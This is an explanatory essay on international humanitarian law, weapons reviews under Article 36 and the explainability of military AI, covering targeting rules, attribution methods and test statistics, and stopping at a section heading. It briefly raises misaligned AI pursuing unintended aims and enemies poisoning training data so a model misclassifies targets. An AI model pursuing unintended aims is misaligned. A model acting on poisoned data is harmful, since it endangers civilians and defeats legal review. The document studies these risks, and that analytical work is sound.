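# Explainability, Weapons Reviews and Accountability under International Humanitarian Law

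## The law of targeting, weapons reviews and opaque military AI

International humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict, is the set of rules that govern how parties fight an armed conflict and whom they must protect. It covers new weapons as well as old ones, and in 2019 the states that discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed that it applies in full to them. Much of the argument since then has been about how well people must understand the weapons they approve or use. Lawyers, armed forces and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes this law, hold in various forms that these people must know enough about an AI-enabled weapon to stay within the rules. What they want is usually called explainability, the degree to which people can get understandable reasons for a system's outputs.

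Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and has been in force since December 1978. Its main rules on attacks also bind states that never joined it, because those rules count as customary law, which arises from what states generally do and accept as obligatory.

### The rules on attacks

The first rule is distinction. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Articles 51 and 52 set out more detailed rules. Civilians are immune from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Indiscriminate attacks are also unlawful, including any attack with a weapon that its user cannot aim at a specific military objective or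 whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires.

An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The ICRC position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to take soldiers to the front. The vehicle may ordinarily be attacked only while it is used this way, though it looks the same to a camera throughout. In cases of doubt, Additional Protocol I presumes that a person is a civilian and that a house, school or place of worship is not serving the enemy's military action.

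Proportionality limits attacks on lawful targets. Article 51 prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose a commander learns that a low-ranking fighter is at home in a crowded block of flats. The fighter is a lawful target, but if the only available bomb would bring down the building, the expected deaths among the neighbours would very probably make the attack unlawful. The treaty does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. Proportionality depends on what the attacker could expect when deciding to attack, so the number of people who in fact died does not settle whether the attack was lawful.

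Article 57 also requires precautions in attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. An attack can satisfy the first two rules and still violate this one. For example, if an air force can bomb an arms factory at night, after the workers have gone home, without losing anything by the delay, it must wait until then.

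These duties fall on people. Article 57 addresses several of them expressly to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC extends the point to those who carry attacks out. In its view, all of these people must determine whether the attack is lawful, are accountable for that determination, and cannot delegate it to a machine. Not every government goes that far. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found states and experts divided over what the law regulates. Some think it regulates effects, so a force may use any mix of humans and machines as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. Others think it also requires humans to make the evaluations. The disagreement matters for explainability because a reliable forecast of what the weapon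 will do may be enough if only effects count, whereas a person who must judge that a target is lawful seems to need some understanding of why the machine selected it.

### The weapons review

The rules so far concern particular attacks, but Article 36 requires an earlier check of the weapon itself. Under the text printed in the ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that binds that state. Lawyers call this check a weapons review or legal review.

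A reviewer first looks for reasons why the weapon would be unlawful whatever the occasion. Boulanin and colleagues list four:

- a specific treaty already bans it, as with chemical weapons and blinding lasers;
- it is of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering;
- it is indiscriminate by nature;
- its intended or expected effect is widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment.

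The third is the difficult one for AI. Reviewers assess a weapon by its normal or expected use and need not consider every possible misuse.

Many weapons pass this stage but would still be unlawful in some circumstances, so the reviewer sets conditions on their use. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, the legal scholar Russell Buchan (2026) imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that selects and engages targets by pre-programmed criteria. Tests show that it tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist that restricts it to the conditions in which it works. If no set of conditions would make its use lawful, the state may not field it.

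More than 170 states are party to the Protocol and therefore bound by Article 36, but whether the duty also exists in customary law is disputed. The United States and Israel are not parties, but both review new weapons. The United States began its reviews in 1974, before the Protocol existed. It conducts them as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Few parties appear to comply with the article. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. States usually keep the results secret, so outsiders can rarely judge how rigorous the reviews are.

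The four stages named in the article cover most of a weapon's early life. At the study stage, when a ministry may only be paying a university to explore an idea, a light review is enough. Development requires a more intensive review, and the state must be satisfied that the weapon is lawful before it enters service. A state that buys a finished system must conduct its own review and cannot rely on the seller's assurances or another government's approval. A material change to a weapon already in service makes it "new" again. According to Buchan, making a drone lighter and more fuel-efficient does not require a second review, but modifying defensive software to pursue an enemy into the enemy's own networks does. The ICRC applies the same reasoning to machine learning, so a state must review a weapon again if further learning changes how it selects or engages targets.

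Commanders still have to judge each attack themselves. A reviewer can find out how often a sensor mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, but only someone who knows the situation on the day can judge whether buses are likely to be on that road, or how much military advantage destroying the troop carrier would bring. In an example Buchan borrows, a soldier who fires blindly into dense woodland because she hears rustling has probably made an indiscriminate attack. She probably has not if she is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence that the enemy plans to attack from those woods. Her rifle would have passed any review, and the two cases differ only in what she knows. Commanders who rely on a machine for part of what they know are in a similar position.

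### Weapons that select targets and software that advises

Autonomous weapon systems are one of two ways in which military AI can enter targeting decisions. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radar reflection, and it applies force when the readings match its target profile, the set of readings it treats as a target. Such a weapon does not have to contain AI. The ICRC counts a landmine as a rudimentary example because a footstep or a passing vehicle sets it off with no human decision at that moment.

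A more typical fielded example is the close-in weapon system, a rapid-fire gun that navies mount on ships to shoot down incoming missiles. It can detect, track and fire on its own because a person may not have time to, but an operator supervises it and can stop it. The legal risk is usually small because an incoming missile is a military objective whenever and wherever it appears, and few civilians are nearby. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons now in use operate within similar limits, against missiles, radars or warships and away from civilians. The ICRC sees those limits loosening as armed forces bring AI into targeting, develop swarms and widen the range of targets.

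A decision support system, such as the Gospel system Israel's forces have used in Gaza, gives people analysis or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. According to Buchan, who draws on press reports, Gospel combines data from many sources to propose buildings and other structures as targets, which human analysts vet before senior intelligence officers make the final choice. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun 2025), another SIPRI study, divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the results. Decision support can shape any of these phases, whereas autonomous weapons belong to the third, though the use of decision support in setting goals is still mostly aspirational.

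The two kinds of system require human judgement at different times. The user of an autonomous weapon has to judge its legality before switching it on, without knowing exactly what, when or where it will strike. In the ICRC's view, the user must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. This is manageable for a gun that fires at missiles over open sea for an hour, but very hard for a weapon that targets trucks near a town for a day, because the trucks may be carrying soldiers in the morning and fleeing families by the afternoon.

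A person using a decision-support system sees a specific recommendation before anyone fires, and a false identification does harm only if someone accepts it and acts on it. In principle this gives much better protection, but it depends on that person having the time, information and inclination to disagree. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an operator who quickly and passively approves recommendations turns the system into something close to an autonomous weapon.

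A single system can also fall on either side of the boundary, depending on its mode. In the American Patriot air defence missile's manual mode, the system detects and selects a target and an operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages by itself. For legal purposes, the settings and orders in force may therefore matter more than the hardware. The distinction also matters for weapons reviews, because an autonomous weapon plainly needs one, but lawyers have not settled how far Article 36 applies to decision support software.

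### Why a trained network is hard to account for

An engineer can program a ship's gun to fire at any object that approaches above a certain speed on a course towards the ship. Anyone who can read that rule can tell in advance what will trigger the gun, and after a mistake an investigator can identify the condition that the wrong object met. A neural network contains no such rule. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. To train the network, engineers run many labelled examples through it, such as images marked "tank" or "bus", and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. The information the trained network uses to tell a tank from a bus is spread across its weights, of which a large model has billions,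 and no single weight stands for a reason. Engineers can read every weight and still be unable to explain why the network answered "tank", so such a model is called opaque, or a black box.

Opacity matters more because good test results do not guarantee good performance in the field. If nearly all the military trucks in the training images stood on dirt roads and nearly all the civilian ones on asphalt, a network could score very well on similar images by relying on the road surface, then fail in a country where farmers drive on dirt. Buchan writes more generally that, without a sound technical explanation, a record of telling combatants from civilians "may be more luck than judgement". Test results are an even weaker guide if the system keeps learning after its review, or if an enemy alters the appearance of objects to deceive it. These problems depend on the system's design. A mine is autonomous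 but easy to explain, and a decision support tool built from written rules may be transparent where one built on a neural network is not.

The ICRC concludes that using an autonomous weapon whose output a person cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing". According to Boulanin and colleagues, people must be able to foresee whether a weapon's effects would be unlawful, administer its operation within the rules on attacks, and trace what it did back to the individuals involved. People might conceivably do all of this through thorough testing, tight limits on use and good records, even with little idea of how the network reaches its outputs. This raises the question of how much understanding the law demands of the reviewer, the commander and the investigator, and whether knowing how a system behaves can substitute for knowing why.

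The other question comes from research on AI safety. It is whether the understanding that the law demands would be enough to expose a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues an aim its designers or users did not intend. The lawyers worry mostly about systems that fail at their intended task, such as a network that mistakes buses for tanks.

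## Explainability, predictability, understanding and traceability

People who demand that soldiers and lawyers "understand" military AI may have several different things in mind. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency and military AI, includes explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability among the meanings of "transparency" in international discussions, and NATO and some defence ministries have written definitions of their own. For the legal argument, three properties matter most besides explainability itself:

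- Predictability is the degree to which people can say in advance what the system will do in given conditions.
- Understanding is what a particular person actually knows about the system.
- Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards what the system received, produced and did, and who decided what.

A system can be predictable even when nobody can explain its decisions. Suppose a navy replaces the written firing rule of a ship's gun with a neural network and tests it on recordings of 50,000 objects approaching over open sea. The network identifies every missile and ignores every gull and airliner. The crew can forecast its behaviour in those conditions with some confidence, though nobody can give a reason for any single decision. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) distinguishes the demand that AI do what people expect from the demand that it do so for intelligible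 reasons.

A system can also be explainable but unpredictable. *Algorithmic fog of war*, a legal study of opaque weapons, mentions that designers may add randomness so that an enemy cannot learn to game a system. A patrol drone that picks its next street with a random number is easy to explain, but nobody can predict where it will be in ten minutes. A landmine is unpredictable in another way. Its mechanism works the same every time, but the people who lay it cannot know whether a soldier or a farmer will step on it. Predicting what a device will do therefore requires knowing its surroundings as well as its mechanism.

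A system can be traceable without being explainable. A tool that recommends targets might store every image, score and software version, along with the name of each officer who approved a strike. After a strike on a bus, investigators could replay the whole sequence and still not know why the network gave the bus a score of 0.93. A mine, by contrast, is easy for anyone to understand but keeps no record.

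These properties often go together. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, its observations on a report it commissioned from Holland Michel, contrasts machine learning with rule-based software, which is more predictable, explainable and understandable because it always gives the same output for the same input. However, a trained image classifier with fixed weights also normally gives the same score for the same picture, so repeatability does not fully explain the difference. The classifier is hard to predict because nobody can say how its score will change if a truck in the picture turns a little or has mud on its side.

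### Knowing what a system does and knowing how it works

A person can understand a system without knowing its internal workings. An operator may know that a detector misses vehicles under netting and confuses buses with troop carriers after dusk. This functional understanding of what a system does, where it fails and what affects it comes from tests and experience. An engineer may lack it despite knowing the network's full architecture. *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, from the French data protection authority (CNIL), suggests that people can find guidance in a model's behaviour without examining its internal workings. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, goes further and argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable, despite claims that they are black boxes.

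An explanation can cover a whole model or a single output. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) quotes a definition of an explanation as something that lets a person understand "a result or the whole system". For example, an explanation of a whole model might be that it relies mainly on a vehicle's outline and hardly at all on its colour, while an explanation of one output might be that the model relied on the canvas cover in a particular photograph.

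In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) connect this to deciding whether to act on a prediction and whether to deploy a model. They warn that a feature that is important overall may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa. Still, explanations of a few well-chosen predictions can expose a fault in the whole model. Their example is a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. Explanations of individual posts showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". In the training data, 99% of the posts containing that word were in the atheism group. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages from outside that dataset.

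Timing matters as well. A reviewer can study explanations for weeks before a system enters service, whereas an operator may have seconds before approving a target. An investigator who wants an explanation after a strike depends on traceability, because most techniques need the exact image and the exact version of the network. If the force has retrained the network since, the explanation will describe a different model. (Researchers use "post-hoc explanation" in another sense, for any explanation that a separate method produces for a model already trained, even if this happens long before anyone uses it.)

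Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it. An explanation identifies the main factors that led to the decision, while a justification gives grounds for thinking it right. A vehicle's canvas cover may fully explain why a network classified it as a military truck. That explanation does not justify an attack, because the justification depends on facts that the image may not show, such as who is in the truck.

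### Four ways to explain one picture

Suppose a drone photographs a truck with a canvas cover on a dirt road, and a network gives it a score of 0.90 for "military truck". Someone wants to know why. A common approach is feature attribution, which assigns each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, does this without looking inside the network:

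1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar pixels, such as the cover, the cab, the road and the trees.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the network on every copy and record its score.
4. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a simple weighted sum that reproduces the scores from the patches present, and show the user the patches with the largest weights.

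In mathematical form, LIME looks for

$$\text{explanation}(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \big[\, L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g) \,\big]$$

Here *f* is the network, *x* is the photograph and *g* is a candidate from a family *G* of simple models. *L* measures how badly *g* reproduces the network's scores on the altered copies, and π makes copies closer to the photograph count more. Ω penalises complexity, for example by ruling out more than ten patches. The result describes the network's behaviour only on images similar to this photograph. Because the copies are random, a second run can give the patches somewhat different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this uncertainty among others.

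SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among the members of a team. *GRALIS* (2026), a paper on attribution methods, gives the contribution of patch *i*, out of a set *F* of *n* patches, as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of patch *i* is the average change in the network's score when that patch joins those already visible, over every order in which the patches could appear. With just two patches, the truck's cover and the road, the network might score 0.10 with neither visible, 0.20 with only the cover, 0.50 with only the road and 0.90 with both. Adding the cover raises the score by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.40 if it comes second, so its contribution is 0.25. The road's is 0.55, the average of 0.40 and 0.70. Together they account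 for the full rise of 0.80, and the user learns that the road mattered more than the cover. With 40 patches there are over a trillion combinations, so software estimates the values.

Both methods depend on what "absent" means. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this definition among the choices that people must state before an attribution is mathematically specified, along with which output it explains and what counts as a feature. Grey patches create pictures unlike any in the training data, so the score may fall only because the picture is strange. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats this problem as a general flaw of methods that alter the input.

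A saliency map shows only how much the score would change if a given pixel changed very slightly. Software computes this gradient, ∂S/∂x, where S is the score and x is the pixel's value, for all pixels in one backward pass through the network, then displays the largest values as bright spots on the photograph. A popular variant, Grad-CAM, uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer, where each value covers a larger area, and produces a coarser heat map. Gradients can mislead when the score is already near its ceiling, because a slight change to any pixel then hardly affects it, though removing the canvas cover altogether might.

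Counterfactual explanations describe what would have changed the network's answer. The software searches for the altered picture x′ that is closest to the original x and that the network labels "civilian truck". If replacing the dirt with asphalt is enough, the user has learned that the network's answer depends on the ground around the vehicle, which is alarming. "Closest" is hard to define. The smallest change to the pixels that flips a network's answer is often a faint pattern that no person can see, so the search has to be limited to realistic pictures. Usually several different changes would flip the answer, and a user who sees only one may take it for the whole reason.

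All these techniques describe a model that nobody can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to read directly. Rudin reasoned that an explanation that matched the opaque model in every case could replace it, and that any other explanation is wrong about the model in some cases. Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, especially where the data consist of meaningful measurements.

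For the truck, a readable model might be a scorecard that gives two points for a canvas cover, two for military paint and one for travelling in a convoy, and classifies the truck as military if it scores four or more. Anyone can work out the answer by hand and see what would change it. But another system, usually a neural network, must first detect the canvas and the paint in the image. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly object that a formula with five to ten features is too crude for text. Some researchers now try to build readability into large networks instead, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* does.

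### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person, and faithful if it reports what actually caused the output. If the network in the example relied on the dirt road, a map that highlights the truck is plausible but unfaithful. The reviewer needs to see a map that highlights the road, even though it looks absurd. Faithfulness is also separate from the model's accuracy. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes reliability, which concerns whether a model predicts outcomes, from faithfulness, which concerns whether a scientist can learn what the model relies on to predict them.

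A well-known experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows that a faithful explanation can help people recognise a flawed classifier. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier called one husky in snow a wolf and one wolf without snow a husky. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

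That is a large change, but the sample was small and no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without the explanation. Anyone could also see and name the shortcut once the explanation had highlighted it.

Two years later, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, asked whether such maps depend on the network at all. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, until nothing the networks had learned was left. A map that reflects what a network learned should change substantially as this happens. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained new networks on them. Because the shuffled labels had no real relationship to the pictures for an explanation to reveal, these networks could memorise their training pictures but only guess on new ones.

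Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. In the first test, these maps hardly changed however many layers were random. Some other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one, a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after much of the network was random, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer resembled the original. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without a network or training data. An operator who sees a crisp outline of a truck may take it as proof that the network recognised the truck, even though an untrained network would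 produce the same outline.

These tests have limits. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data, and that guided backpropagation passed modified tests on purpose-built tasks. Nobody knows what the correct map is for an ordinary photograph. Passing also proves little about a map's accuracy, since a map can change with the model's weights and still misrepresent the reasons for its output. Designers still use the tests on newer models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, reports that the maps of an image classifier designed to be interpretable changed greatly when its weights were randomized.

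### How faithful the methods are now

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, dealt with the lack of a known correct answer by planting a shortcut themselves. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one training set they stamped a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In another they stamped it on half of each, which made it useless, and a third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first set learned the shortcut. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being a clue.

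If attribution methods reveal what a network has learned, they should give the watermark much more importance in networks that used it as a clue than in networks trained on pictures where it was useless. Five popular methods, including a version of SHAP, gave it little more. A watermarked area got about twice the average importance in both kinds of network. Whether the picture contained a watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method, while the difference in training explained only 2 to 3%.

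A reviewer looking for a learned shortcut gains little from a map that highlights the watermark whether or not the network has learned to rely on it. Such a map may still be faithful, because an unfamiliar mark may disturb the network. The networks trained without watermarks did perform slightly worse on watermarked pictures.

Results outside image recognition are also modest. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's values for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. In one of its two set-ups, the correlation was 0.26 for the size of a feature's effect on the output and about zero for its direction. Language models' accounts of themselves can also be plausible without being faithful, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness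 an open validation problem.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the faithfulness of an explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In the truck example, one of these measures, sufficiency, is high if the network still classifies the image as "military truck" when given only the highlighted patches. Another, comprehensiveness, is high if the network's score for "military truck" collapses when those patches are removed. If the cover and the road are each enough on their own for that classification, an explanation that highlights only the cover has high sufficiency but low comprehensiveness, because the road keeps the score up when the cover is removed. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the right measure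 depends on what the explanation is for. A military that requires "faithful" explanations would therefore also have to specify the test they must pass.

### The tank detector that learned the weather

A decades-old story about neural networks makes a good thought experiment, though it probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trains a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs of woodland. The network does perfectly on photographs the researchers had held back but fails on new ones, because all the original tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions back to the early 1990s and finds no primary source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, the army and whether the clue was clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. The story likely began with a talk in the early 1960s,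 where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested that a tank-finding network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The published tank research of that time, by Kanal and Randall, mentions no such failure.

Suppose an army's tank detector had learned to distinguish dark photographs from bright ones instead of recognising tanks. As long as tanks appear under cloud and empty woods in sunshine, the detector is entirely predictable, and the army can log every photograph, score and decision without noticing anything wrong. An officer who tests it on tanks on a sunny day will quickly discover the failure. That officer then has a functional understanding of when not to rely on the detector, even if nobody works out that brightness is the cause.

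Some kinds of explanation would help much more than others. In a readable model, the fault would be obvious because the rule would be a brightness threshold. A counterfactual search would find it if the software could brighten the whole picture. LIME might well miss it, because it explains a prediction by the presence or absence of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that this cannot explain a model that calls sepia-toned pictures "retro", and overall brightness, like sepia tone, is a property of the whole picture.

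Clark and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the legend. They took 15,000 photographs of vehicles and 15,000 of animals, then brightened half of the vehicle pictures and darkened half of the animal pictures. Networks trained on these pictures scored 0.97 on similar ones and 0.64 when brightness was no longer a clue. The importance that four of the five attribution methods assigned to brightness depended on how bright the test picture was, and hardly at all on whether the network had learned to use brightness. The fifth method, deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation, gave somewhat different results for the networks with the shortcut. The drop to 0.64 was a much clearer sign of the shortcut, but the researchers found it by testing for a shortcut they had planted.

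## Whether a weapons review can approve a system it cannot explain

Article 36 does not mention explanations, so the case for demanding one at the review rests on an inference about what the reviewer has to find out:

1. The reviewer must forecast how the weapon will behave in its normal or expected use.
2. Test results support that forecast only if the use resembles the tests in every respect that affects the weapon's behaviour.
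3. Nobody can tell whether it does without knowing what the system relies on.
4. A reviewer who does not know what the system relies on therefore cannot clear it.

Few lawyers dispute that a reviewer has to forecast a weapon's effects. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, treat this foresight as a condition of any meaningful review. It is harder to say whether "knowing what the system relies on" requires an explanation of how the system reaches its outputs, or whether well-designed tests may be enough. Goussac and Liivoja lean towards explanation in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), where they write that without it, a system's reliability can be difficult, and perhaps impossible, to assess.

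Buchan, who warned that a good test record without an explanation may be luck, draws a milder conclusion than the fourth step. He puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they fail, the reviewer may still approve it on condition that it is used only for defence, only in stable and predictable environments, or only under direct human control throughout. The reviewer refuses approval only if such conditions are technically impossible or would not be enough.

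### Indiscriminate by nature

The ICRC goes further, arguing that opacity can make an autonomous weapon indiscriminate by nature, because people who cannot understand, predict or explain its output cannot direct it at a specific military objective or control its effects. This finding would be much more serious than a poor test result, because no conditions of use could make the weapon lawful. The ICRC thinks weapons that keep learning after an attack begins are likely to be indiscriminate by nature. It is also sceptical of complex swarms, whose members may together do things that nobody programmed, because a commander could rely only on probabilities.

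The phrase "understand, predict or explain" could be read as banning a weapon only if people can do none of the three, or as banning it if even one is missing. The ship's gun with a neural network is predictable but unexplained, so it is lawful on the first reading and banned everywhere on the second. The second reading is hard to reconcile with the legal definition, which concerns aim and effects, because a crew can aim a weapon that nobody can explain, as long as it behaves reliably.

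A case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia supports the more lenient reading. *Algorithmic fog of war* notes that the tribunal treated the M-87 Orkan, a rocket launcher, as an indiscriminate weapon because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. The rockets were well understood but too inaccurate to use against a city. If poor performance can make a fully explained weapon indiscriminate, good performance should also count in favour of a system that nobody can explain.

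The ICRC nevertheless holds that a reviewer needs a system that is understandable, predictable and explainable. One of its reasons is that the reviewer must also check that the weapon will allow the state to meet its duties after an attack. A state that has to investigate a strike may need to know why the weapon selected its target, even if the reviewer could forecast the weapon's behaviour perfectly.

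### What a clean test record proves

Armed forces have long approved weapons on test data. A reviewer can assess a new shell by how often and how far it misses its target, without understanding the chemistry of the propellant. *Algorithmic fog of war* points out that the law does not require perfect accuracy, which no weapon has ever had, and that an isolated malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful. Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, quotes two specialists who describe reliability as "subject to statistical confidence bounds" rather than as passing or failing one test.

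Suppose an army wants to field an armed ground vehicle that recognises and fires at military trucks. In each trial, testers drive a civilian vehicle past it and record whether it engages, which in service would be an unlawful engagement. They run 300 trials and it never does. If *p* is the true probability of a wrongful engagement, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

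$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 trials without a wrongful engagement, the upper bound on the true rate is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a wrongful engagement.

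A bound of 1% is compatible with five wrongful engagements a day on a road that carries 500 civilian vehicles a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a wrongful engagement. A single wrongful engagement among the 300 trials would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. The law does not specify an acceptable figure. Boulanin asks whether identifying the correct target 80% of the time would be enough, and answers that it depends on the target, the weapon's effect and the environment. *Algorithmic fog of war* urges states to consider what numerical standard they would accept for opaque AI.

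The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they are a fair sample of the encounters the vehicle will have, and that the vehicle behaves in service as it does in testing. If the testers used only ten vehicles and drove each one past 30 times, and the network's output depends only on which vehicle is in view, they have in effect run ten trials, and the bound is about 26%.

If all 300 trials took place in desert and the army sends the vehicle to farmland, the number of farmland trials is zero and the formula gives a bound of 100%. The desert results alone can't rule out any error rate on farmland, though the actual rate may be well below 100%. If a share *w* of the vehicle's encounters will be on farmland and the rest in desert, the overall bound is (1 − *w*) × 1% + *w* × 100%.

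| Clean trials in desert | Clean trials on farmland | Where the army uses the vehicle | 95% upper bound on wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | Desert only | 1% |
| 300 | 0 | 90% desert, 10% farmland | 10.9% |
| 300 | 0 | Farmland only | 100% |
| 300 | 30 | Farmland only | 9.5% |
| 300 | 300 | Farmland only | 1% |

The reviewer has to start again unless there is some reason to think that the terrain makes no difference. The desert trials also count as evidence about farmland if engineers can show that the network responds to the shape of a truck and ignores the ground, but not if it has learned to treat vehicles on sand as harmless. In a weapons review, an explanation can add to a forecast mainly by giving the reviewer grounds for applying results from one set of conditions to another.

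Physics supplies those grounds for a shell. Gunners know that wind, air density and barrel wear affect where it lands, and that the crop in the target field does not. Nobody has a comparable list of what does and does not affect a neural network's output, so pointing out that other weapons pass review on test data only partly answers the argument. Goussac and Liivoja conclude that established test methods do not transfer straightforwardly to AI. A model may be brittle as well as opaque, performing worse when conditions differ from its training data. An enemy may also have tampered with those data so that the model misclassifies certain targets, which tests under normal conditions would not reveal. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, likewise finds that existing engineering practice works for conventional weapons but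 needs to change for testing AI.

Tests can also supply some of the missing knowledge. The testers could drive the same vehicles over sand, ploughed soil and asphalt and see whether the network's scores change. A test of this sort produced the drop in performance that revealed the planted brightness shortcut. The third step of the argument is therefore convincing only if "knowing what the system relies on" includes this kind of functional understanding. It does not establish that the reviewer needs an explanation of how the network works internally.

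However, testers can vary only the conditions they think of, and the combinations multiply quickly. Five terrains, four kinds of weather, and day and night make 40 sets of conditions. Bounding the failure rate at 1% in each would take 12,000 trials without a failure, not counting tests with camouflage or decoys. *Algorithmic fog of war* quotes two computer scientists, Doshi-Velez and Kim, who say that no one can list all the scenarios in which a complex system may fail. Simulations are cheaper than field trials, but Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano warn in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) that realistic ones remain particularly hard to build for AI.

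### Restrictions as a substitute

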